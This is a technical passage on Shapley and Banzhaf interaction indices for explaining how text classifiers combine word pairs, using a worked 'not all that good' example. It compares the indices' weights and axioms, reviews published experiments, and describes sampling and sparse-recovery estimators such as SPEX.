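where t is the number of words in the context T. The weights depend only on t and sum to 1 over all contexts, so choosing an index means deciding how much of the text should surround the pair during the measurement. The result is the same for "not" with "good" as for "good" with "not", unlike in the directed indices that some researchers use.

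### Five indices and their weights

The Shapley interaction index (SII) weights contexts as if the two words were joined into one unit and shuffled randomly with the other n − 2 words. The words that land before the unit form the context. The unit is equally likely to land in any of n − 1 positions, so every context size from 0 to n − 2 is equally likely. The Banzhaf interaction index (BII) weights contexts as if each of the other words were included independently with probability 1/2.

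Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley-Taylor index also starts from a shuffle, but without gluing the pair. The context is the set of words that land before both i and j, so it tends to be short. The index's order is the size of the largest sets that receive a score, which is 2 for pairs.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, take a different route. They approximate the value function by a formula with a constant, one coefficient for each word and one for each pair:

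$$\hat v(T)=e_\varnothing+\sum_{i\in T}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq T}e_{ij}.$$

The coefficients minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the formula and the real scores, and the interaction of two words is their pair coefficient. Faith-Banzhaf gives all coalitions the same weight. Faith-Shap requires the formula to match the blank text and the full text exactly, and gives every other coalition of k words a weight proportional to $1/\bigl[\binom{n}{k}k(n-k)\bigr]$. With four words, a coalition of one or three words gets twice the weight of a coalition of two.

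The definition doesn't involve discrete derivatives, but Tsai and colleagues prove that the pair coefficients are weighted averages of them. For Faith-Banzhaf, this average equals the BII, and the two indices differ only in what they assign to single words.

| Index | Weight of one context of size t | Total weight of all contexts of size t |
|---|---|---|
| SII | $\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}$ | $\frac{1}{n-1}$ |
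| BII, Faith-Banzhaf | $\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}$ | $\binom{n-2}{t}\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}$ |
| Shapley-Taylor | $\frac{2}{n}\Big/\binom{n-1}{t}$ | $\frac{2(n-1-t)}{n(n-1)}$ |
| Faith-Shap | $\frac{6\,(t+1)!\,(n-t-1)!}{(n+1)!}$ | $\frac{6(t+1)(n-t-1)}{(n+1)\,n\,(n-1)}$ |

For "not" and "good", n is 4 and the contexts have zero, one or two words.

| Context | Discrete derivative | SII weight | Faith-Shap weight | BII weight | Shapley-Taylor weight |
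|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −3.0 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| all | −3.0 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| that | −3.0 | 1/6 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| all, that | −1.8 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Index | | −2.60 | −2.64 | −2.70 | −2.80 |

Multiplying each derivative by its weight and summing gives −1.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.6 = −2.60 for the SII and −0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.54 = −2.64 for Faith-Shap. The BII is the plain mean, −10.8/4 = −2.70. Shapley-Taylor gives −1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −2.80. The more weight an index puts on the last context, the only one where "all that" softens the negation, the closer its result is to zero.

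### When the indices agree

The indices disagree only because of effects that involve three or more words. If no larger set containing the pair has a nonzero Möbius coefficient, the discrete derivative is the same in every context, so every weighted average of it is the same too. Without the +1.2 effect of all four words together, "not" and "good" would interact by −3.0 in every context and on every index. Dhamdhere and colleagues note that the SII and their own index agree in games without effects of three or more words. *TT-FSI* (2026) adds that Faith-Shap reproduces every coalition's score exactly in such games.

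When more than two words interact, each index gives a pair a different share of the effect. Thies and colleagues write every such index as a weighted sum of Möbius coefficients, with weights that depend on the size of the word set. For a set of s words, each pair in it receives a share of 1/(s−1) under the SII, 6/[s(s+1)] under Faith-Shap, 1/2^(s−2) under the BII and 2/[s(s−1)] under Shapley-Taylor. With s = 4, these shares are 1/3, 3/10, 1/4 and 1/6, which reproduce the four results above (for example, −3.0 + 1.2/3 = −2.60). With s = 10, the share is still 1/9 under the SII but only 1/256 under the BII, so a pattern that needs all ten words barely changes a pair's BII.

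These shares matter most for pairs with no effect of their own. The Möbius coefficient of the pair "all" and "that" is zero, so its whole interaction comes from the two larger sets. The interaction is 0.70 under the SII, 0.66 under Faith-Shap, 0.60 under the BII and 0.40 under Shapley-Taylor. The highest value is nearly twice the lowest, whereas for "not" and "good" they differ by less than a tenth.

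### How much the heavily masked text counts

The total weight of a context size is the weight of one context multiplied by the number of contexts of that size, which is $\binom{n-2}{t}$. For the SII the factorials cancel:

$$\frac{(n-2)!}{t!\,(n-2-t)!}\cdot\frac{t!\,(n-t-2)!}{(n-1)!}=\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Every context size therefore gets the same total. For the BII, the total follows the binomial distribution of the number of heads in n − 2 coin tosses, so it peaks when the context contains half the words. For Shapley-Taylor, the ratio of $\binom{n-2}{t}$ to $\binom{n-1}{t}$ is (n−1−t)/(n−1), so the total falls linearly as the context grows. Faith-Shap's total follows a parabola that is highest in the middle and low but not negligible at both ends.

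The differences are small in a four-word sentence but large in a twenty-word one, where each pair has 18 other words around it.

| Other words left in place | SII | Faith-Shap | BII | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 31.6% | 24.7% | 4.8% | 52.1% |
| 6 to 12 | 36.8% | 50.5% | 90.4% | 36.8% |
| 13 to 18 | 31.6% | 24.7% | 4.8% | 11.1% |

More than half of the weight in a Shapley-Taylor score falls on texts in which at least 13 of the 18 surrounding words are missing. The empty context gets 10 per cent of the weight, and the full sentence gets about 0.5 per cent. If the classifier handles nearly blank text badly, Shapley-Taylor will be the first index to be affected. The BII gives almost no weight to nearly blank text, but it also gives almost none to the nearly complete sentence, which is the input most like what people write.

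*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the SII in a form that makes the comparison easier. Suppose one keeps each of the other words with probability x and takes the expected discrete derivative. The SII is the average of this expectation as x runs evenly from 0 to 1. In the example game, the context contains both "all" and "that" with probability x², so the expectation is −3 + 1.2x² and

$$\int_0^1(-3+1.2x^2)\,dx=-2.60.$$

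The BII is −2.70, the value of the same expression at x = 1/2. Shapley-Taylor averages the expression over x with the density 2(1−x), which gives more weight to low values of x. Faith-Shap uses the density 6x(1−x), which gives more weight to values near 1/2.

A game in the Faith-Shap paper shows how a few small coalitions can determine the sign of an interaction index. Eleven people can work on a task. One person alone produces nothing, and a group of k ≥ 2 people produces k units minus 0.1 for every pair in the group. The discrete derivative for two people is +1.9 when nobody else is there, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 in the remaining 502 of 512 contexts. Tsai and colleagues argue that the interaction should be close to −0.1. The BII is −0.11 and Faith-Shap is −0.09, but the SII is 0 and Shapley-Taylor is +0.1. These last two are higher because the SII gives the empty context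 10 per cent of the weight and Shapley-Taylor gives it 18 per cent.

In their second game, a family builds wind turbines, and the cost per turbine falls as more members take part. A single member pays nothing because the family already owns one turbine. The discrete derivative is therefore negative in the empty context but positive in the other 511. Faith-Shap is +0.07, the BII is +0.09, the SII is −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor is −0.29.

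The SII and Shapley-Taylor calculate correctly. When a task needs two people, a group of two really does achieve a lot, and someone who cares about small groups would want an index that reflects this. But for a text classifier, the smallest groups are one or two words among masks. A strange score on such an input is at least as likely to come from the masks as from anything the classifier does with real sentences.

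An average can also be zero when the interaction is strong in every context. Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss a majority game, which with three players returns 1 if at least two are present. A comment filter that reacts to any two of three insults is an example. Without the third insult, the other two have a discrete derivative of +1, since both are needed. With the third present, it is −1, since either one is enough. The SII is therefore 0 for every pair, which Dhamdhere and colleagues regard as a defect. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3, but only because the empty context has two-thirds of the weight. Faith-Shap and the BII also give 0 with three players. Only the two derivatives, reported separately, describe how this filter behaves.

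### Which explanations add up to the prediction

An explanation of order 2 gives a score to every word and every pair. It satisfies efficiency if these scores sum to the classifier's score for the full text minus its score for the blank text. Shapley values already sum to this difference, so adding the SII of every pair makes the total wrong. In the example game, the Shapley values sum to the required −0.2, but adding the six SII scores, which sum to +0.3, changes the total to +0.1.

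Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a simple repair, which subtracts half of each pair's score from the Shapley value of each word in the pair. Only the word scores change. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) calls a general version for larger sets n-SII. The next table compares the result with the three other complete explanations. The error in the last row is the root mean squared difference, over all sixteen coalitions, between the sum of an explanation's terms and the real score.

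| Term | n-SII | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| not | −1.30 | −1.24 | −1.30 | −1.00 |
| all | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.45 | 0 |
| that | −0.40 | −0.34 | −0.45 | 0 |
| good | +1.60 | +1.66 | +1.55 | +2.00 |
| Six pairs together | +0.30 | +0.06 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Total | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.20 |
| Error over all coalitions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

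Faith-Banzhaf has the smallest error because it is defined to minimise the unweighted error, but it is off by 0.45 on the full sentence. Faith-Shap and n-SII are exact on the full sentence and have similar errors elsewhere, which is consistent with the remark in *shapiq* that pairwise SII also solves a best-fit problem with slightly different weights. Shapley-Taylor is exact for the blank text, single words and the full sentence, but has the largest overall error.

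The single-word scores also have different meanings. Shapley-Taylor's +2.00 for "good" is the score of "good" alone. In the other three columns, "all" and "that" have negative scores, although adding either word to a coalition never lowers its score. These negative scores offset pair scores that include part of the three- and four-word effects. Because the formula has to fit as a whole, the negative score for "all" does not mean that it is a negative word.

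### Why the usual axioms leave a choice

For single words, four axioms determine the Shapley value. Linearity requires that when two value functions are added, each word's scores add too. Symmetry requires equal scores for words that the classifier treats identically. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a word that never changes the value, and efficiency fixes the sum of the scores. Suppose an effect of size c appears only when three particular words are all present. Every other word is a dummy, the three words are interchangeable and the scores must sum to c, so each of the three gets c/3. Every value function is a sum of effects like this, each requiring some set of words to be present, so linearity determines the scores for all value functions.

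Once pairs receive scores too, the same argument no longer determines the scores. If each of the three words gets a and each of the three pairs gets b, the axioms require only that 3a + 3b = c. Shapley-Taylor has a = 0 and b = c/3, while Faith-Shap and n-SII have a = −c/6 and b = c/2. The axioms also allow a = c/3 and b = 0, so an index that gives each word its ordinary Shapley value and every pair a score of zero satisfies all four. Choosing among these indices requires a further condition, and each proposal adds a different one. The table follows the comparison by Tsai and colleagues.

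| Property | SII | BII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry, dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Recursion | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Interaction distribution | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Best fit to all coalitions | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Consistency under merging | no | yes | no | no | yes |

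The recursion axiom defines the interaction of two words as the difference between one word's value when the other is present and its value when the other is absent. If "not" is always present, the Shapley value of "good" among the remaining three words is −0.4. If "not" is always absent, it is +2.2. The SII is the difference, −2.6. With Banzhaf values, the same subtraction gives −0.55 − 2.15 = −2.70. Tsai and colleagues consider this axiom less natural than the original four, but it is the easiest of them to explain to someone who already uses Shapley values. Choosing recursion means giving up the efficiency axiom.

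Dhamdhere and colleagues call the loss of efficiency "inflation". A three-word effect of c gives each pair an SII of c/2, so the three pairs together receive 3c/2. For a product of n features, the total across pairs is n/2 times the effect. The scores are too large only if they are meant to divide c among the pairs. Each c/2 is correct as a simple average, because two of the words interact by c when the third is present and by 0 when it is absent.

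Shapley-Taylor instead adds the interaction distribution axiom, which keeps the effects of larger sets out of the scores of sets below the chosen order. According to *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025), all effects above the chosen order go only to the top-order terms. The index is efficient and its word scores are easy to read, but those scores depend only on one-word texts, and the pair scores have the bias towards masked text described above.

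Faith-Shap also requires the formula to be a best fit, so its pair coefficients depend on which other terms the formula includes. Allowing triples changes its score for "not" and "good" from −2.64 to −3.24, and adding the set of all four words changes it to −3.00. The score of −3.24 can't be an average of the discrete derivatives, because they range from −3.0 to −1.8. Only the coefficients of the largest sets in the formula are such averages, and *SHAP-IQ* reports that nobody has found a simple expression of that kind for the smaller sets. Shapley-Taylor changes from −2.80 to −3.00 when triples are allowed. The SII and BII stay the same because they have no maximum order. Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor scores therefore need to be reported with their maximum order.

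### The case for the Banzhaf index

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue in *High Dimensional Model Explanations* that an explanation of a classifier should satisfy symmetry, monotonicity, a limit condition and generalised 2-efficiency, and prove that only the BII satisfies all four. Monotonicity requires a set of words to have a larger interaction in one classifier than in another if its discrete derivative is at least as large in every context and larger in some. The limit condition sets the interaction of all n words together equal to their Möbius coefficient. Generalised 2-efficiency requires that if two words are merged into a single unit, the unit's interaction with a third word equals the sum of the two words' separate interactions with it.

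The SII also satisfies symmetry, monotonicity and the limit condition, so the choice between the SII and the BII depends only on merging. In the example game, the BII of "not" is 0.3 with "all" and 0.3 with "that". After merging "all" and "that", the BII of "not" with "all that" is 0.6, the sum of the two scores. The SII scores are 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 0.8, but the score after merging is 0.6.

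Patel and colleagues show the same discrepancy in a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) trained on census records. Two columns in the records hold the same information about education. For one person, the SII of marital status was −0.032 with one column and 0.123 with the other. These sum to 0.091, but the SII of marital status with the merged column was 0.161. The example illustrates the axiom, but it isn't evidence that the BII describes the forest more accurately.

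Their example from language is "isn't", which one parser might leave whole and another might split into "is" and "n't". They claim that the BII makes the two parsers' results consistent. That is true if the classifier receives the same input both times and only the grouping of the players changes. But if the parser also prepares the classifier's input, the two versions produce different scores, and no axiom connects them. Merging also affects pairs outside the merged unit, which the axiom doesn't cover. For example, treating "all that" as one unit changes the BII of "not" and "good" from −2.70 to −2.40.

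A second argument for the BII doesn't depend on merging. Patel and colleagues point out that the BII of a pair is its coefficient in the best-fitting quadratic formula when all coalitions count equally. Hammer and Holzman proved this in 1992, and Faith-Banzhaf uses the same fit. The fit gives the BII a clear meaning without requiring a view about fair division, but it raises the question of why a text with half its words missing should count as much as the real one.

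They also tested the idea on film reviews, using a random forest that was 73 per cent accurate. "Not" and "bad" each had a negative influence, but their joint score was strongly positive. "Very" was slightly positive alone and strongly negative together with "bad". These results make sense, but the three published examples were selected for being intuitive, and the SII might well have produced the same signs. The paper also wrongly gives the BII of a pair as c for a product of three features with coefficient c, whereas its own formula gives c/2.

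*shapiq* instead prefers Shapley-based indices for explaining features, partly because they reduce to the familiar Shapley values when only single words receive scores. This keeps them continuous with existing practice, whereas the argument from the merging axiom is about consistency between groupings. Patel and colleagues concede that there is little evidence that mathematically justified explanations help people understand a model's decisions.

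### Three indices on the same film reviews

Tsai and colleagues compared Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor and the SII on a text classifier. They trained BERT on the first two sentences of film reviews, on which it reached 82 per cent accuracy. They used the probability of "positive" as the score and deleted the words outside each coalition. For each review they estimated the indices from a sample of coalitions (4,000 for Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor), and they published the 15 largest terms for five reviews.

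The three indices rank the same pair first in four of the five reviews. The exception is a review that opens "Truly appalling waste of space", where Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor rank "appalling" and "waste" first, but the SII ranks "tried" and "watch" first. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the strongest pair under all three is "Never" and "forgot", with values of 0.818 under Faith-Shap, 1.077 under Shapley-Taylor and 1.166 under the SII. The last two can exceed 1, even though the score is a probability, because a discrete derivative combines four probabilities.

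The indices agree on the top-ranked pair but not on the pairs below it. The four pairs with the largest absolute interactions are listed below for the review "I still remember watching Satya for the first time. I was completely blown away."

| Rank | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blown, away: +0.293 | blown, away: +0.345 | blown, away: +0.318 |
| 2 | remember, blown: −0.158 | the, first: +0.191 | was, remember: +0.237 |
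| 3 | time, away: −0.127 | time, first: +0.182 | remember, blown: −0.180 |
| 4 | completely, away: −0.101 | watching, for: −0.169 | time, Satya: −0.167 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree on the first pair but have no others in common. The weights may explain some of this difference. Shapley-Taylor puts its weight on cases where few other words are left, and a classifier might react to the fragments "First time" and "the first" in those cases. Estimation may also contribute. The review has 14 words and therefore 16,384 coalitions, so the published scores are estimates, and the estimation method for Faith-Shap shrinks weak terms towards zero, while the other two methods don't.

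Inconsistencies in the paper suggest that the errors are not small. The Faith-Shap value for "blown away" is 0.283 in the summary table and 0.293 in the detailed list. For "only" and "good" in another review, the two figures are −0.375 and −0.243, a gap of 0.13, larger than most differences between neighbouring ranks. The SII list for the "blown away" review also contains "remember, was" at −0.074, which appears to duplicate the second-placed pair with the opposite sign, although each word occurs only once in the review. The comparison is good evidence that a very strong interaction appears whichever index one picks, but it can't show which index ranks the weaker pairs correctly, because nobody knows the true ranking for this classifier.

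### Matching the index to the purpose

Testing whether a classifier combines two words doesn't require scores that add up to the prediction. The Shapley interaction index (SII) and the Banzhaf interaction index (BII) are the natural candidates because neither depends on a maximum interaction order. The SII is preferable when versions of the sentence with few words missing should noticeably influence the result, or when readers already work with Shapley values and will ask how "not" changes the Shapley value of "good". The BII is preferable when the classifier's scores for nearly blank text look unreliable, or when the same analysis has to work for both words and groups of words. In a long text, the BII describes the classifier's behaviour with about half the words missing, and a report should say so.

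Faith-Shap suits a different task, explaining one prediction in full with words and pairs. Its terms sum to the prediction and also approximate the scores of the other coalitions. If the aim is to predict how the classifier will score masked versions of the text, and the original's score need not be matched exactly, Faith-Banzhaf is the better choice because its average error is lower. Shapley-Taylor is best kept for short texts whose fragments are meaningful inputs on their own, such as search queries or product titles. Its word scores are easy to interpret for these texts, and a weight of 10 per cent or more on the bare pair is not a disadvantage.

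No index replaces the discrete derivative in the full sentence, which takes four model calls and measures the interaction in the text as written. For "not" and "good" it is −1.8, a weaker interaction than any of the five indices gives. Reporting it beside the index shows whether an interaction that is strong on average is also present in the original sentence.

When a text is short and every coalition has been scored, all five indices can be computed from the same scores without running the classifier again. If they have the same sign and similar sizes, the choice hardly matters. If they don't, the pair's interaction changes with the amount of surrounding text, and the mean discrete derivative for each context size will show how. The analyst should still choose the main index before seeing the results, because choosing among five indices afterwards makes it easier to find an interaction for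 the pair they hoped for.

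## Estimating the index with a limited number of model calls

A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 coalitions. Scoring every coalition once gives the exact index of all 190 pairs, but this takes almost three hours at 10 milliseconds per model call, and more than a day at 100 milliseconds. Each additional word doubles the time. A 14-word sentence has only 16,384 coalitions, so the exact calculation, which has no sampling error, is usually practical up to about that length. For longer texts, the analyst has to estimate the index from a sample of coalitions.

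### Sampling contexts one pair at a time

The most direct estimator draws many random contexts for a pair of words, computes the discrete derivative in each with four model calls, and averages the results. For the BII, it keeps each of the other words with probability 1/2. For the SII, it draws a random context size and then randomly selects that many of the other words.

The standard error, an estimate's typical distance from the true index, equals the standard deviation of the discrete derivative across contexts divided by the square root of the number of contexts sampled. The four derivatives of "not" and "good" in the example game (−3.0 three times and −1.8 once) have a standard deviation of 0.52, so 100 random contexts, or 400 calls, would give a standard error of 0.05. That is precise enough for one suspected pair, but 2,000 calls divided among 190 pairs would allow only two or three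 contexts per pair.

Permutation sampling roughly doubles the number of contexts per pair for the SII with the same number of calls. It puts the words in random order and adds them to a blank text one at a time, scoring each step. For two neighbours in the order, the context is all the words before them. These steps already provide three of the four scores needed, so only the score with the later word and without the earlier one requires an extra call. One ordering of 20 words gives 19 discrete derivatives for 38 new calls, so 2,000 calls give about five contexts per pair.

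For a 20-word sentence, 422 model calls are enough to measure every pair's interaction exactly in two contexts. The empty context requires the blank text, the 20 single words and the 190 bare pairs, and the full context requires the original sentence and every version with one or two words missing. These measurements show how each pair interacts in isolation and in the sentence as written, but the two contexts carry only 2/19 of the weight in the SII and almost none in the BII.

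### Using every call for every pair

Pair-by-pair sampling uses each score for one pair only, or for a few neighbours in an ordering, although every score contains information about all 190 pairs. For the BII, a short derivation shows how to use it. The BII is the sum of the discrete derivatives over all contexts, divided by 2ⁿ⁻². Any coalition consists of a context plus both words of the pair, one of them or neither, so each of the 2ⁿ coalitions appears in that sum exactly once. Its score has a plus sign if the coalition contains both words or neither, and a minus sign if it contains exactly one. Writing σ for this sign,

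$$\mathrm{BII}_{ij}=\frac{1}{2^{n-2}}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\sigma_{ij}(S)\,v(S)=4\times\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{S\subseteq N}\sigma_{ij}(S)\,v(S).$$

The BII is therefore four times the mean of sign × score over all coalitions. For "not" and "good", the sixteen signed scores in the example game sum to −10.8, so their mean is −0.675 and the BII is −2.70, as before.

To estimate the index, one draws m coalitions by tossing a coin for each word, scores them, and multiplies the mean of the signed scores by four. The same m scores can be used for every pair because only their signs change from pair to pair. The next table shows what three calls would contribute to the estimates for three of the six pairs in the example.

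| Coalition | Score | not, good | all, that | not, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not, good | −2.0 | −8.0 | −8.0 | +8.0 |
| good | +2.0 | −8.0 | +8.0 | +8.0 |
| not, all, that | −1.0 | +4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

Each entry is 4 × sign × score. Individual entries are far from the true values (−2.70, 0.60 and 0.30), but their average over many calls comes close.

One should subtract the mean score from every score before averaging. This centring doesn't change the index itself, because the plus and minus signs balance over all coalitions. In a sample they don't balance exactly, so a nonzero mean adds noise to the estimate. If the scores vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is about three times as noisy without centring as with it. Thies and colleagues prove that their limit on the noise can't be tightened in general, using the example of a classifier that gives every text the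 same score. All its interactions are zero, but the uncentred estimates still vary from sample to sample.

With centred scores, the standard error is about

$$\frac{4\times\text{standard deviation of the scores}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, then 2,000 calls give a standard error of 4/√2000 ≈ 0.09 for each pair, and the same calls can be used for every pair. The formula doesn't include the number of words, so a longer text needs no more calls for the same precision unless its scores vary more.

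This estimator is still much less efficient than pair-by-pair sampling for a single pair. In the example game, it needs about 25 times as many calls to measure the interaction between "not" and "good" to the same accuracy, because a discrete derivative cancels the effects of the surrounding words, while a single score includes them. Sharing the calls across all 190 pairs more than makes up for this.

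Scoring each coalition together with its complement, the words it left out, removes much of the extra noise. If a coalition contains both words of a pair, its complement contains neither, so both scores enter the estimate with the same sign. Each word is in exactly one of the two texts, so its separate effect adds the same amount to the sum of every such pair of scores, and centring removes that amount. In the example game, this cuts the standard error for "not" and "good" by about two-thirds with no extra calls.

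### False alarms among 190 pairs

An estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is conventionally significant at the 5 per cent level. With a standard error of 0.09, the limit is about 0.18. But even if none of the 190 pairs interacted, nine or ten on average would exceed this limit by chance and be wrongly listed as interactions. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate of 0.05 by the number of tests, 190, which raises the limit to about 3.65 standard errors. The chance of even one false alarm is then at most about 5 per cent, even when estimates for different pairs are correlated because they share the same model calls.

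| Model calls | Standard error | Limit for one pair | Limit for 190 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 8,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 32,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The table assumes that scores have a standard deviation of 1 and that samples aren't paired with their complements. Halving a limit takes four times as many calls. An interaction whose true value equals the limit is detected only half the time. With 2,000 calls, a pair needs a BII of about 0.44 to have a 90 per cent chance of detection. Failing to detect an interaction is therefore weak evidence that the words don't interact.

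A statistically significant interaction may also be too small to matter. Almost no pair of words has an interaction of exactly zero in a neural network, so with enough model calls nearly every pair becomes significant. It is better to decide beforehand on the smallest interaction that would matter, say 0.3 in log-odds, and to report the estimate with its interval.

### Reuse and stratification for the Shapley interaction index

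SHAP-IQ extends the reuse of samples to the SII and other indices. It multiplies each signed score by a factor equal to the index's weight for the context divided by the probability of drawing that coalition. This factor is always 4 for the BII with coin tosses, but it varies widely for the SII. For example, if one draws the coalition's size first, with all sizes equally likely, then in a 20-word sentence the coalition of just the two words has a factor of 210, while the full sentence has a factor of about 1.1. A few rare coalitions can therefore determine the estimate.

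Thies and colleagues prove that with this way of sampling, the variance of an SII estimate for a pair can grow in proportion to the number of words. For 20 words, 2,000 calls and scores between −1 and 1, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.17 on the standard error. They also show that drawing coalitions in proportion to the index's own weights lowers the bound to 0.09. For the BII, this means including each word with probability 1/2, so the same sample is ideal for every pair. For the SII, the ideal probabilities depend on the pair, so no single sample is ideal for all 190 pairs. This is a practical reason to prefer the BII, in addition to the reasons based on axioms.

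SVARM-IQ reduces the noise by stratification. It averages the scores within groups of similar coalitions, then combines the group averages. For each pair, it groups coalitions by context size (the number of other words present) and by whether they contain both words of the pair, only the first, only the second or neither. The four group averages for each context size give an average discrete derivative, and the SII is the plain mean of these derivatives over all context sizes. In the example game the derivatives are −3.0, −3.0 and −1.8, and their mean is −2.60. No score has to be multiplied by 210 any more, and a constant added to all scores cancels exactly. However, 20 words make 76 groups per pair, so a small sample leaves some of them nearly empty.

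### Fitting all pairs at once

When one measures the interaction between "not" and "good" with the reuse estimator, the effects of "terrible" and "masterpiece" add noise. A regression can account for these effects by fitting the Faith-Banzhaf formula, which has terms for single words and pairs, to the sampled scores. Only joint effects of three or more words then remain as noise, and the pair coefficients estimate the BII. KernelSHAP-IQ fits the Shapley version with different weights.

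The scores in the example game have a standard deviation of 1.47, and the best formula with words and pairs misses them by 0.21 on average. In a longer sentence with the same ratio between these two numbers and far more calls than coefficients, fitting such a formula would give a standard error about seven times smaller than plain reuse. Plain reuse would need about 50 times as many calls to match it.

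The regression must estimate 211 coefficients for a 20-word sentence and 5,051 for a 100-word text, and it needs more model calls than coefficients to be stable. Thies and colleagues describe KernelSHAP-IQ as accurate, but slow and in need of many samples in larger games. This is seldom a problem for sentences, since 2,000 calls are more than nine times the number of coefficients for 20 words. When fewer calls are available, the lasso, a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero, keeps the fit stable. However, it also biases the estimates, so the ordinary formulas for standard errors no longer hold.

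### Sparse recovery with SPEX

A 1,000-word document has 499,500 word pairs, too many to estimate a coefficient for each. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a small number of word sets account for most of the variation in the scores (sparsity). It looks for these sets with a method from error-correcting codes, without listing every pair.

SPEX represents the scores with Fourier coefficients. The coefficient of a set of words is the mean of sign × score over all coalitions, where the sign is plus if the coalition contains an even number of the set's words and minus if odd. For two words, this is the same sign as in the reuse estimator, so the BII of a pair is exactly four times its Fourier coefficient. Pairs with large coefficients therefore have a strong BII.

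The method starts with eight random patterns of words and builds all 256 combinations of them. It scores the 256 resulting masked texts and transforms the scores into 256 sums. Every Fourier coefficient of the text is part of one of these sums, and because only a few coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.

To find which word set produced it, SPEX scores the 256 texts again with certain words switched, so that present words become absent and absent words become present. Switching changes the sign of a coefficient if its set contains an odd number of the switched words. If the unknown set is "not" and "good", switching "not" alone reverses the sign, while switching both leaves it unchanged. Each round of switching therefore shows whether the set contains an odd or even number of the switched words. The small coefficients in the same sum can make some of these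 results wrong, so Kang and colleagues choose the switches using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communication. This lets the decoder identify the set despite a few wrong results.

Once SPEX has identified a set, it subtracts its coefficient from the other sums that contain it. This may leave another sum with a single large coefficient, and SPEX continues until it finds no new sets. The design uses three independent groups of patterns. It takes 21,504 calls for a text of 12 to 36 words, which is 2 per cent of the calls that an exact calculation needs for 20 words, and 43,008 calls for about 1,000 to 2,000 words. With four random patterns instead of eight, the shorter texts need 1,344 calls.

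Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. Sentiment contains 160 film reviews, and the score was a DistilBERT classifier's logit for "positive". HotpotQA and DROP each contain 100 questions about passages of text, and a small Llama model from 2024 answered them. For these questions, the score was the model's log-probability of repeating its original answer, adjusted for length. The players were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. An unknown-word token replaced any players left out.

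The table shows how well each explanation predicted the scores of 10,000 new random masks per example, measured by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average score. It compares SPEX with LIME, which has only single-word terms, and with Faith-Banzhaf regressions that include pairs, or pairs and triples. A dash means that the regression required too much computation to run.

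| Data and length | SPEX | LIME | Up to pairs | Up to triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.90 | – |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
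| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | – | – |

SPEX clearly beats explanations without interactions, and it is the only method here that finds interactions in texts of hundreds of words. But an ordinary pairwise regression is nearly as good for a sentiment classifier on a single sentence, and the regressions do slightly better on HotpotQA passages of 16 to 63 sentences. SPEX is therefore worth its complexity for long texts, but not for the single sentences where most people would look for an interaction between "not" and "good".

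R² also measures the explanation as a whole. In the example game, the best formula without interactions reaches an R² of 0.73, and adding pairs raises it to 0.98. This increase of 0.25 is a better check on the pair estimates than the total R².

In another test, Kang and colleagues removed the few words or sentences that each explanation ranked as most influential and measured how far the output moved. On short film reviews, SPEX did about as well as the pairwise methods. On passages of 32 to 63 units in the other two datasets, it did better than all of them, and on longer texts it beat the single-word methods. HotpotQA also comes with human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. At every budget, the ten strongest interactions found by SPEX contained more of the labelled sentences than those found by the third-order regressions. In one passage of 128 sentences, its strongest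 three-sentence interaction consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. This agreement shows that the explanations are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

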